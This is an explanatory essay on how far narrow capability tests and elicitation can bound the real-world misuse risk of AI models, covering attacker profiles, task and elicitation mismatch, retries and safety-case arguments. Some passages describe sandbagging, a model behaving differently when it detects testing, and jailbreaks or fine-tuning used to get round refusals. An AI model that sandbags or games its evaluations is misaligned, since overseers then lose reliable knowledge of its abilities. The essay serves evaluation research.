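# When narrow capability tests reliably measure the real-world risk of an AI model

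## Capability tests, elicitation and the people who might misuse a model

AI developers and several government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone break into computer networks, make a biological weapon or deliberately do comparable harm. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what restrictions. Most of these tests are narrow. Evaluators pick a small set of tasks, usually short ones that a program can score, and record the share the model completes.

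Whether a model completes 5% or 90% of a set of test tasks, evaluators need further argument to infer real-world harm from its score. The tasks may be easier or harder than a real attack, and the evaluators may have put more or less effort than a criminal would into getting good performance out of the model. A criminal may also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as having no laboratory.

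### The four steps of a capability test

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides a capability test into four steps. First, evaluators name the harm and choose a number that measures it. Second, they build a proxy task, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. Third, they try to get the model to perform as well as it can on the proxy, which is called elicitation. Finally, they extrapolate from the proxy back to the harm. According to the essay, this gives an upper bound on the harm measure for a particular model in a particular setting.

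Suppose, for example, that evaluators fear amateur criminals will use a model to break into small companies and hold their files to ransom. They measure the harm by the number of companies that lose files this way in a year. They cannot test the model on real companies, so they set up forty practice machines, each with a planted security flaw and a hidden line of text that proves entry. Security specialists call these capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluators connect the model to a command line, write instructions that suit it and let it try each machine several times, and it gets into twelve of them.

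The hard part is using a score of twelve machines in forty to estimate how many companies would be attacked per year. A ransom attack includes work that none of the exercises contain, such as choosing a victim, escaping notice inside the network and collecting the money. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the American standards agency NIST, makes the general point that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. If the amateur has an independent 50% chance of completing each of four other steps, he would finish only one attempt in sixteen, even with a model that broke into every machine. The exercises can also understate the risk, because some small companies may leave easier openings than the exercise designers planted, and a criminal who can try thousands of companies does not need a high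 success rate.

### Means of elicitation

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, lists the usual techniques. Prompting takes the fewest resources. It means choosing the wording of the instructions, for example to tell the model to plan first and split the task into parts. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command. Some scaffolds run several copies of a model that criticise one another's answers.

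Evaluators also decide how much computing power to use. They can set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write on one task, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A larger budget gives the model more room to reason and correct mistakes. Evaluators can also allow repeated attempts, running a task many times and either keeping the best answer or counting the task as solved if any run succeeds.

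The remaining techniques change the model. Fine-tuning is further training, for instance on worked examples of the task. A helpful-only model, which developers keep for testing, is a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

In an early set of guidelines, the research nonprofit METR (2024) gave three reasons to improve a model before testing it, even when the product on sale is the unimproved version. An attacker may be able to modify the model if its developer has published it or a thief has copied it. Even without modification, a popular model has many users trying many approaches, and it is hard to predict how much clever prompting and tools will increase what they can do with it. Outside evaluators may also worry that a developer has tuned the model to fail the specific tasks in the test without removing the underlying ability.

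In METR's procedure, evaluators first improve the model's performance on practice tasks, which are kept separate from the test tasks. Under a companion protocol from METR (2024), they then run the test tasks with a suitable token budget and number of runs for each, read the failed runs, and sort the failures by cause. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cut off the instructions or the model refused on ethical grounds. A little more work would remove these, so the evaluators fix them or count the run as a success. Others look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, and these count as failures if honest effort on the practice tasks did not fix them. Some failures fall in between because fixing them involves a trade-off. A model that checks every step may use up its token budget, but one that checks less will make more errors on other tasks. METR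 called its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

How much elicitation is enough depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. If testers get less out of the model than that attacker would (under-elicitation), their estimate is too low, and if they get more than he could (over-elicitation), it is too high. The same score can be too low for one attacker and too high for another.

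### Who the attacker might be

Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), describes attackers by six attributes, each with a scale of four or five levels: skill with AI models, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The table shows one plausible way to rate four familiar types of attacker on these scales.

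| Attacker | Skill with AI models | Knowledge of the field | People and equipment | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Writes prompts for a public service | None, or basic concepts | One to four people with consumer devices | Under $1,000 | Up to a week |
| Trained expert | Builds software around a model | Works and solves problems alone | One to four people with access to an institution's facilities | $1,000 to $50,000 | One to six months |
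| Funded group | Retrains a downloaded model | Several skilled specialists | 12 to 30 people with set roles and their own equipment | $50,000 to $1 million | One to six months |
| State programme | Develops new methods | Leading specialists | Over 100 people with large facilities | Over $10 million | Over six months |

Real attackers may not fit any single row of the table. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of domestic extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of knowledge and patience.

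The same model changes these attackers' chances of success by very different amounts. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height and an attacker's resources to a ladder with some of its rungs already in place. A model adds rungs, which matter only if they bring that attacker up to that gate.

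Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Uplift depends on who is using the model. If a model gives sound advice on laboratory work with viruses, a novice with no laboratory or materials is still far from being able to carry out a biological attack, but a trained biologist who has both and lacks one technique may now be able to. A state programme may already employ people who know the technique, in which case the model saves it some time. A ransomware attack needs no laboratory, so a model may take an amateur most of the way to carrying one out, while an experienced criminal who could already do it can work faster and attack more victims.

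The choice of attacker therefore affects technical settings that look neutral, such as the number of attempts a model is allowed. Zhang asks whether success within five attempts or within a hundred better reflects the time and money an attacker can sustain. A failed attempt on a practice machine only uses computing power, but on a real network it might alert the defenders.

Redwood Research argues that a red team, a group of evaluators who play the attacker, must be at least as capable as the people it represents. Checking this mostly means comparing labour and skill. In Redwood's example, a hundred full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably more skilled. It is hard to think of a red team that could stand in for the strongest attackers, such as a state programme. NIST lists this problem among the field's main difficulties, since evaluators may lack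 the attacker's time, infrastructure or rare expertise, and some realistic simulations would be dangerous or unethical.

A novice can also do more with a model than their own skill would allow, because anyone can download a good scaffold once someone publishes it. Redwood suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers, but a developer cannot take back a model it has published. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, suggests matching elicitation to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, then adding a margin for better techniques or treating the result as valid for a limited time.

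### Ability, compliance and actual harm

A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Capability is what the model can do under good elicitation, which is separate from whether the version available to users complies when someone asks. The Redwood essay doesn't draw a precise line between skills and dispositions and uses a practical definition instead. Refusals are often easy to get around with fine-tuning or a jailbreak, which is a prompt that defeats the refusal training. For this reason, METR counts a refusal as a spurious failure and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers maintain low-refusal versions for assessment. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is harder to deal with because the model gives a poor answer instead of openly refusing.

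*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately measures the hazardous knowledge a model discloses when asked directly, how well the service resists persistent attempts to get round its rules, and how usable the output is when the model complies. Jin and colleagues argue that knowledge alone overstates the risk, since a knowledgeable model may refuse. A good record of refusal can also hide risk, because a model that turns down most requests may give usable instructions in the few cases where it answers. They call all three dangerous capability, a broader use of the term than METR's or Redwood's, and state that even together the three do not measure realised harm.

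Actual harm also depends on people and circumstances. NIST lists attackers' motives, resources and constraints, and society's defences. An attacker may already have better tools than the model, and controls on dangerous materials may affect the outcome more than anything a model can explain. Musheno gives the example of propaganda, which a model can write in any quantity without supplying an audience that trusts it.

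### What a result can rule in or rule out

The threat distribution is the mix of tasks that real attackers would attempt, together with the skill, tools, budget and access they would have. The test distribution is the mix of tasks and elicitation methods that evaluators use. A result has external validity to the degree that it holds outside the test setting, which depends largely on how closely the test distribution resembles the threat distribution.

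Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harmful output depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, assumed threat and sampling method as well as the model, so the rate can change even when the model doesn't. For example, a token limit can stop a model halfway through a task. If evaluators claim to measure what the model can do, that limit makes the measurement invalid. If they claim only to measure the model with a particular scaffold and budget, the measurement is sound, and the limit becomes a problem of external validity, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) observes. The result then doesn't cover an attacker with a larger budget.

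Evaluators use test results either to rule a harm in, by showing that a model can enable it, or to rule it out, by showing that the model cannot. One reproducible success is strong evidence for ruling a harm in. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to elicit it. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

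Kaur thinks this goes too far, and for common failures the arithmetic supports Kaur. If a model produces harmful output in 1% of independent trials, 299 trials will all come out clean less than 5% of the time, so that result is decent evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate is one in 100,000, 299 trials will all come out clean more than 99% of the time, so the same result gives the evaluators almost no information. Krueger's statement fits rare and catastrophic harms much better than frequent ones. Even for frequent harms, the calculation applies only to the kind of trial the evaluators ran.

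A success on a capability test is also limited evidence that a model poses a real-world risk. If a fine-tuned model completes a proxy task when given a hundred attempts, the result shows that someone able to fine-tune the model and make that many attempts could complete that task. Showing that they could carry out the other steps needed to cause harm requires separate evidence.

### Question sets, bottleneck tests and simulated attacks

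The quickest kind of test is a question set. Evaluators prompt a model with hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. Zhang describes a set of 322 questions, written by doctoral-level virologists, on the practical know-how of virology laboratories. Developers often use question sets to compare models. If a new model consistently scores below an older one that they have already judged safe to release, they infer that it poses no greater risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this inference becomes less reliable as models approach a level of concern, where a small gain in score could correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability.

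A bottleneck test targets one skill that experts believe an attacker cannot do without. If novices fail at biological weapons because they cannot carry out laboratory procedures, evaluators test whether the model can guide a novice through them. If the model can't, that can be enough to rule out the whole attack, however good the model is at everything else. But this works only if the experts are right about the bottleneck and the attacker has no way around it. The Forum notes that an attacker could combine two models that make up for each other's failures, and that a model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's.

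The most realistic design simulates a substantial part of an attack from beginning to end. Evaluators might ask novices to work through a harmless version of the main laboratory steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how many finish. In computer security, they might place the model in a closed test network and see whether it can find a flaw and carry out an intrusion without human guidance. Evaluators then don't have to guess which skill is the bottleneck. But such simulations are expensive, and the Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model. With few participants, random variation can hide a real effect. Organisers also give participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to arrange alone, so a simulation can overstate the danger even when every step is realistic.

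## When a test result carries over to a real threat

How much a mismatch between the test and the threat distorts a score is easiest to see with a little notation.

Let s(x, e) be the probability that a model completes task x under elicitation e, and let A(P, e) and A(Q, e) be the averages of s(x, e) over two mixes of tasks, P and Q. P is the mix that real attackers would attempt, and Q is the mix in the test. If a particular attacker, a, can manage elicitation eₐ, that attacker's real success rate is A(P, eₐ), whereas the evaluators, using their own elicitation e∗, measure A(Q, e∗).

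### Task mismatch and elicitation mismatch

The two averages differ in both tasks and elicitation. To separate these causes, add and subtract A(P, e∗), the score the evaluators would have got by running the attacker's tasks with their own elicitation:

A(Q, e∗) − A(P, eₐ) = (A(Q, e∗) − A(P, e∗)) + (A(P, e∗) − A(P, eₐ))

The first bracket on the right is the task mismatch, because only the tasks change inside it, and the last is the elicitation mismatch, because only the elicitation changes. A positive number means the test overstates the attacker's success, and a negative number means the test understates it.

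In an invented test, 80% of the tasks are written questions about laboratory work and 20% are hands-on steps. With the evaluators' elicitation, the model succeeds on 90% of the written questions and 20% of the hands-on steps. A real attempt is 20% written questions and 80% hands-on steps, and the attacker is a novice who can get the model to succeed on only 60% of the written questions and 10% of the hands-on steps.

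| | Written questions | Hands-on steps | Average over the test's mix (80/20) | Average over the threat's mix (20/80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' elicitation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Novice's elicitation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The evaluators report 0.76, but the novice's real rate is 0.20. Task mismatch accounts for 0.42 of the 0.56 difference (0.76 minus 0.34), and elicitation mismatch accounts for the remaining 0.14 (0.34 minus 0.20).

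The total drop is the same in either order, but the amounts attributed to elicitation and tasks depend on which changes first. Changing elicitation first lowers the figure from 0.76 to 0.50, a drop of 0.26, and changing the tasks then lowers it to 0.20, a drop of 0.30. The evaluators' extra skill adds 0.3 on a written question but only 0.1 on a hands-on step, so it adds more on a test with many written questions. An evaluator who finds that better prompting adds 26 points on the test tasks should therefore not expect the same gain on the attacker's tasks.

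The two errors can also cancel. Suppose a trained expert fine-tunes the same model and gets 0.95 on written questions and 0.7 on hands-on steps. On the threat's mix of tasks, his success rate is 0.75, almost exactly what the test reported. The match is luck, because the task mismatch still makes the test result 0.42 too high, while the elicitation mismatch now makes it 0.41 too low. If the evaluators improved only their elicitation or only their choice of tasks, the test would become less accurate for this attacker.

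Evaluators can reduce elicitation mismatch by deciding in advance which attacker the test represents. Zhang recommends writing down, before the test, how much elicitation effort corresponds to each level of attacker skill. A study that gives participants one afternoon may also understate what an organised group could do with the same model over several months.

Task mismatch is harder to measure because nobody has a good sample of real attacks. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from users of chat services. Requests within the public sets resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. However, most of those users were not attacking anything, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. The public sets may resemble attackers' requests more than ordinary ones, as their designers intended.

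### When the scored success is not the harm

The score s(x, e) measures success as the test defines it, rather than the harmful outcome. This adds a third error, A(P, eₐ) − H, where H is the average probability that the attacker's attempts cause the harm. The measured score minus H is the sum of the task mismatch, the elicitation mismatch and this third error.

Suppose evaluators in the invented test pass a hands-on step when the model's written instructions match an expert's checklist. If only half of the novice's scored successes would work in a real laboratory, his success rate falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the test overstates it by 0.66. The checklist can also lead evaluators to undercount successes, for instance if it leaves out an unusual method that works.

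Automatic scoring makes this problem common. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals, and in some experiments they counted an answer as useful if it contained one particular keyword. This is quick to check, but an answer can contain the keyword and still be useless to someone trying to make the chemical. Even a complete and correct answer does no harm by itself, and Jin and colleagues note that the outcome also depends on any filter that screens the model's output.

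H also differs from uplift, which is the increase in the attacker's success rate from using the model. If the novice would succeed 4% of the time with a search engine and 10% with the model, the uplift is six percentage points. Evaluators need a comparison group, or at least a good estimate of what the attacker could do without the model, before they can attribute the harm to it.

### Attackers choose what to attack

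If evaluators knew P, they could correct for task mismatch without running a new test. They would recalculate the average success rate using the attacker's weights for each type of task, much as a pollster reweights a sample with too few young people. In the example, this lowered the average from 0.76 to 0.34. The correction requires separate scores for each type of task.

Reweighting also assumes that the weights stay the same. This holds for polls, because voters don't change their age in response to one, but attackers who discover where a model is useful will move to those tasks, which makes P depend on s.

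Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its attacks on one type of target and in none of its attacks on 49 others. Its average success rate across the fifty types is 1.2%, but an attacker who knows which type is weak will attack only that type and succeed 60% of the time. The relevant figure for him is the highest success rate, s(x, eₐ), among the tasks open to him.

An attacker who doesn't know which type is weak has to search. If he makes one attempt on each of ten types picked at random from the fifty, he has a one in five chance of including the weak one, so his chance of success is 12%. If he makes one attempt on all fifty, it is 60%. His chance therefore depends on what he knows and how long he can keep trying. The weak type may also have nothing worth stealing. Evaluators who test only ten of the fifty types at random will also miss the weak one four times out of five.

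Risk analysts met the same problem in bioterrorism. The American Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. A National Research Council committee criticised it for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) explain in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* that analysts have successfully used probabilities to study natural hazards and engineering failures, but terrorists and hostile states can observe a defender's vulnerabilities. They can then choose to attack where the defence is weakest.

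Game theory models an opponent's choices, but *Insider threat modeling* (2019) points out that it typically assumes each side's beliefs are common knowledge, which is unrealistic for a criminal and his victim. For capability tests, evaluators can take a simpler precaution that helps a lot by reporting the highest success rate for any type of task next to the average.

That precaution helps only with tasks that the evaluators ran. In Kaur's extreme case, the test almost never includes a certain kind of task, and attackers attempt almost nothing else. A test with no harmful results is then compatible with any real-world rate of harm, even one close to 100%. Evaluators need an assumption linking P to Q, and no number of further trials from Q can replace it.

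### Attackers retry

If a model completes an attack in 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the model looks nearly harmless in a short test. The chance that all 300 attempts fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a success rate of p and n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same arithmetic made 299 clean trials good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. Evaluators who run 300 trials are as likely to see a success as an attacker who makes 300 attempts. The test becomes less reliable when the attacker can try many more times than the evaluators did, or when one unlucky set of trials is enough to mislead the evaluators. For example, Kaur calculates that after 520 trials without a harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence. At that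 rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once.

The reasoning above assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the other 99. With one try per task, it scores 1%, the same expected score as a model with a 1% chance of solving each task. But an attacker who needs the first model to solve one of the other 99 tasks gains nothing by retrying. Evaluators can tell the two models apart by running each task many times. Test questions can also be dependent, because many are variations on a few templates. Kaur calculates that if each template has 25 variations and answers within a template are even weakly correlated (0.1), the test is only about as precise as one with 29% as many independent questions.

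If an attacker succeeds on 1% of his attempts, and each failure carries a 2% chance that defenders notice and stop him, he has only about a one in three chance of ever succeeding, however many times he tries. But an attacker who learns from his failures may do better than 1% on later attempts. Evaluators miss both effects when they restart a practice machine after every run.

Jones and colleagues tried to predict from a small test what would happen over many more attempts. They generated large numbers of requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions and estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each one. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest ones, after a suitable transformation, rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values in a set of 100 to 1,000 requests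 and extended it to sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. It helps estimate how risk grows with the number of requests, including retries. However, it assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt, so it does not account for attackers choosing their requests.

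### Chains of necessary steps

Attackers succeed more often than an average score suggests when they can retry and choose their approach, and less often when several steps must all work. If an attack has four independent steps with success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.70, but the whole attack succeeds only 7% of the time because the rates multiply.

The average also measures improvement poorly. If a new model completes the three easy steps every time, the average rises to 0.78 and the attack's success rate to 10%. If it instead doubles its success rate on the hard step to 0.2, the average rises only to 0.73, but the attack's success rate rises to 15%. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes the same pattern in agents' records, where a localised failure can severely limit a system's practical use while its overall benchmark scores go up.

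The hard step matters much less if the attacker can do it himself. An attacker who completes it 80% of the time without help would succeed at the whole attack 58% of the time. Zhang suggests giving the model hints during the test that cover the parts of the task the assumed attacker already knows, so that evaluators don't record a failure at a step where he needs no help.

How much retries help an attacker complete a chain of steps depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose each of four steps has a 10% chance of success and the attacker can make a hundred attempts in total, each at a single step. If every failure sends him back to the beginning, he needs four successes in a row, and his chance of finishing is under 1%. If he keeps his progress after a failure, he needs any four successes in a hundred attempts, and his chance is over 99%.

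In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to milestone tests, in which evaluators divide a long task into stages, start the model from a prepared position at each stage, and record whether it reaches the next. If each of k stages has success rate p and the model gets B attempts in total, its chance of finishing the task is roughly Bpᵏ if failures erase all progress, and (Bp)ᵏ/k! if progress is kept, provided these figures are small.

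In a 2024 test, two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four stages. A reanalysis aimed to establish, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the whole task was at most 1%. The results support that conclusion for up to 185 attempts by an attacker who loses all progress after each failure, but for only ten by one who can save his work.

Both figures depend on three assumptions that the test did not check: the model does no better at a stage it reaches by itself than it did from the prepared position, there is no other route to the goal, and success at different stages has no hidden common cause. For example, two steps that each succeed 10% of the time will both succeed 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if each succeeds exactly when the model knows a particular fact. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis which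 reported that milestone tests can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

### What ruling a harm out requires

Evaluators who want to rule a harm out don't need an accurate estimate of the attacker's success rate. They need an upper limit on it. Let r be one route to the harm, such as one kind of intrusion against one kind of target. Let h(r, eₐ) be the probability that the attacker causes the harm by that route, and let s(r, e) now be the success rate on the proxy task for it. Evaluators can rule the harm out if, for every route the attacker could take,

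h(r, eₐ) ≤ s(r, eₐ) ≤ s(r, e∗) ≤ a small number.

Each part of this line places a condition on the test:

- h(r, eₐ) ≤ s(r, eₐ) holds if the proxy is necessary for the harm, meaning that nobody could cause the harm by this route without being able to do the proxy task.
- s(r, eₐ) ≤ s(r, e∗) holds if the evaluators' elicitation is at least as good as the attacker's.
- s(r, e∗) is small if the model did badly on the test, with an allowance for chance. How small it must be depends on the number of attempts. If no attempt succeeds with probability above 0.01%, a thousand attempts succeed at least once with probability of at most 10%, whether or not they are independent.

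The words "every route" mean that evaluators must test all the workable routes. If they leave one out, the attacker can use it, and their results on the others don't limit what he can achieve.

A test can give a valid upper limit on risk even when its overall estimate is badly wrong. In the invented test, the overall score of 0.76 was nearly four times the novice's real success rate. But the separate score of 0.2 on hands-on steps is still an upper limit on his rate of 0.1 on those steps, because the evaluators were better than he was at eliciting the model's capabilities. If he cannot avoid those steps and 0.2 is low enough, the test is sufficient to show that the risk he poses is acceptable.

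Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what a full argument of this kind might look like in computer security. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Their central claim is that a model cannot raise a technically skilled person without security training to the level of an apprentice in the field. They break this down into claims about finding flaws in critical infrastructure and exploiting them, and choose a set of capture-the-flag exercises to test each one. To set a pass mark, evaluators need to know how well both the untrained person and the apprentice do on the same exercises with only an internet search.

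Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the easiest attacks instead of trying to list every one. They reason that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This makes coverage manageable, but it depends on ranking the attacks accurately by difficulty. Some tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a model, in which case its failure on the supposedly easiest attacks is weak evidence about the rest. For attacks nobody has anticipated, they rely on monitoring after release and the ability to take the model offline.

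How much elicitation a test needs also depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated. If the attacker is sophisticated, they want evaluators to keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain and no spurious failures remain. They also want independent reviewers to read the records of individual runs.

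Evaluators can check part of this with a positive control, a model known to have the ability in question. If a red team elicits the ability from such models 90% of the time and mistakenly reports it in safe models only 10% of the time, one failed campaign against a new model is substantial evidence that the model is safe. Kaur calculates that it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed set of questions, if an unsafe model would give a harmful answer once in a thousand and an acceptable model would do so half as often. Developers often build such reference models, but according to Kaur, almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them. The control is also less informative if the new model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

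### What ruling a harm in requires

To rule a harm in, evaluators need a lower limit, so the inequalities point the other way. They have to show, for at least one route, that

h(r, eₐ) ≥ s(r, eₐ) ≥ s(r, e∗) ≥ a worrying number.

A model's success on a test carries over to a real threat only if someone who can complete the test task could cause the harm with the other resources they have. The attacker must also be able to use the methods evaluators used to draw out the capability. Evaluators don't need to test every route to the harm, because one is enough.

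The best elicitation method for ruling a harm out can therefore be the wrong one for ruling it in. If a model fails a task even when evaluators use every available technique, weak attackers probably can't get it to do the task either, but a success under those conditions shows only that strong attackers could. Success with simple prompts can show that even a novice is already dangerous, but a failure rules out harm from hardly any attackers. It often makes sense to run the same tasks at both levels of effort.

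A proxy can also be necessary without being sufficient. A model probably has to be able to answer virology questions to help someone make a biological weapon, at least if that person doesn't know the answers, but this ability is far from sufficient. Conversely, completely breaking into a realistic network by one method may be close to sufficient for a ransom attack, but it isn't necessary because other methods exist.

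| | The model fails the proxy | The model completes the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy necessary for the harm | Rules this route out, if the elicitation was at least as good as the attacker's | Leaves the question open |
| Proxy sufficient for the harm | Leaves the question open | Rules the harm in, if the elicitation was within the attacker's reach |

Most quick tests use proxy tasks that measure, at best, an ability necessary for causing real harm, since a task that demonstrated sufficient ability would usually be dangerous to run. These tests are therefore informative mainly while models fail them. When models begin to pass, developers need a different kind of argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts this shift more generally. Early safety cases will probably argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, but if capabilities keep growing, developers will eventually have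 to argue that a capable model won't be used to cause it.

### Whether a failed test can limit what an attacker achieves

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, doubt that evaluators can meet the conditions for ruling harms out. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed its tests: that evaluators have considered all the relevant ways of causing harm, that a model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones, and that evaluators have adequately elicited the model's abilities. These assumptions match the conditions of coverage, a necessary proxy and strong enough elicitation.

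Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators would need enough expertise to find every route an attacker could find and to understand those routes as well as the attacker does. They would also need advantages the attacker lacks, such as a helpful-only model. The assumptions are much harder to justify for a model that acts on its own, since it might notice routes that no human would think of. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

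In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart make the stronger claim that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in the original test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. They add that a model that fails at parts of a task might learn what it lacks while working on the whole task.

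The example shows convincingly that a low score can reflect poor elicitation, but not that every upper limit is impossible to establish. Evaluators can't determine the highest score that any method could get from a model. But to rule out misuse, they only need s(r, e∗) to be at least as high as s(r, eₐ) for the attackers they are worried about.

Redwood Research bases its argument on a distinction between two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, modifying or building software around a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on how dangerously the model itself might behave if real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. Developers may use the same techniques for both, but they need different evidence to show that each has worked.

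Human-bounding elicitation relies on a red team that stands in for attackers. If Redwood's hundred contractors can't get a model to complete a task that an attack requires, a less skilled person with the same model and less time will probably fail too. Evaluators can draw this conclusion without knowing the most the model can do. The wider public may discover better methods than the red team, but the red team can use any that people publish, just as a lone attacker can. Redwood makes this argument only for deployments in which the model and the circumstances of its use do not change.

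Barnett and Thiergart accept much of this. Their second paper says evaluators could in principle assess misuse of existing models if they outperformed attackers, and that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs. But they denied that evaluations at the time met this standard, and thought it extremely likely that those evaluations missed important routes or abilities. So the claim that tests give only lower bounds holds for a model's full potential, but it is too strong for what a specified human attacker can do with the model. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires a comparison similar to Redwood's, in which a red team argues that it is sufficiently competitive with bad actors.

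Comparing a red team with real attackers is easiest when there are few attackers, as with lone terrorists. Amateur cybercriminals probably far outnumber any red team, so together they can make many more attempts and may find a weakness it missed. The red team has to allow for all those attempts even if it is better than each attacker individually.

The comparison also assumes that the model treats the red team and the attacker alike. If the model sandbags during testing, even an excellent red team may get less out of it than a novice later does. Developers can test for this with generalization-bounding elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model on one set of tasks and checking whether hidden ability appears on another. Redwood notes that this can fail if the model underperforms only on the tasks that the developer left out of training.

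A state programme may be stronger than any red team. Barnett and Thiergart point out that governments keep their capabilities secret, so evaluators cannot tell how good their elicitation would need to be. Goemans and colleagues mention that a state may hold a private collection of software flaws, which would be better training data than evaluators can get. They suggest setting the pass mark conservatively to leave a margin. Barnett and Thiergart see less reason to worry about a model that neither exceeds human ability nor makes attacks much cheaper, because a state may find it easier to use its own specialists than to elicit the model's capabilities.

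If a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are published or stolen, evaluators lose most of their advantages over attackers at once. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. An evaluator's upper limit on what outside users can do with the model therefore depends on the developer's computer security. A well-resourced red team may still outperform a novice who has the weights, but the limit holds only if that advantage lasts as long as copies of the model exist.

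Better elicitation methods developed after a test can invalidate its result, even if the original red team was strong. Suppose a model completes 15% of a necessary task under the best current elicitation, and evaluators consider anything below 20% acceptable. A new scaffold that raises performance by a third would bring the model to 20%, which is no longer acceptable. Repeating the test, as Redwood suggests, helps only while the developer can still restrict access to the model. To rule out misuse of a published model, evaluators would have to forecast improvements in elicitation over its useful life, and Redwood doubts that any red team can stand in for the entire machine learning research community.

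## Experiments that change the effort and realism of a test

Researchers can measure how much a new scaffold or a larger budget adds by giving the same model the same tasks twice and changing only the elicitation. In the notation above, they hold x fixed and vary e in s(x, e). Other experiments make the tasks more like a real attack. Most of this work is in computer security, where a program can check whether an attack succeeded.

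### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests for language models. Its buffer-overflow tasks use small programs that copy an input into a block of memory without checking its length. An input that is too long spills into the neighbouring memory and can change what the program does. The model reads the source code and has to supply an input that makes the program print a score it could never reach in normal use. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on these tasks, and Meta concluded that existing models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

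Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model had to answer immediately in a fixed format, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. A human researcher would try an input, watch what the program did with it and adjust it. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, let a model work the same way. It gave the model up to 16 steps per attempt and four tools: a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations and building exact inputs, a debugger for running the program and inspecting its state, and a reporter that submits an answer for automatic checking.

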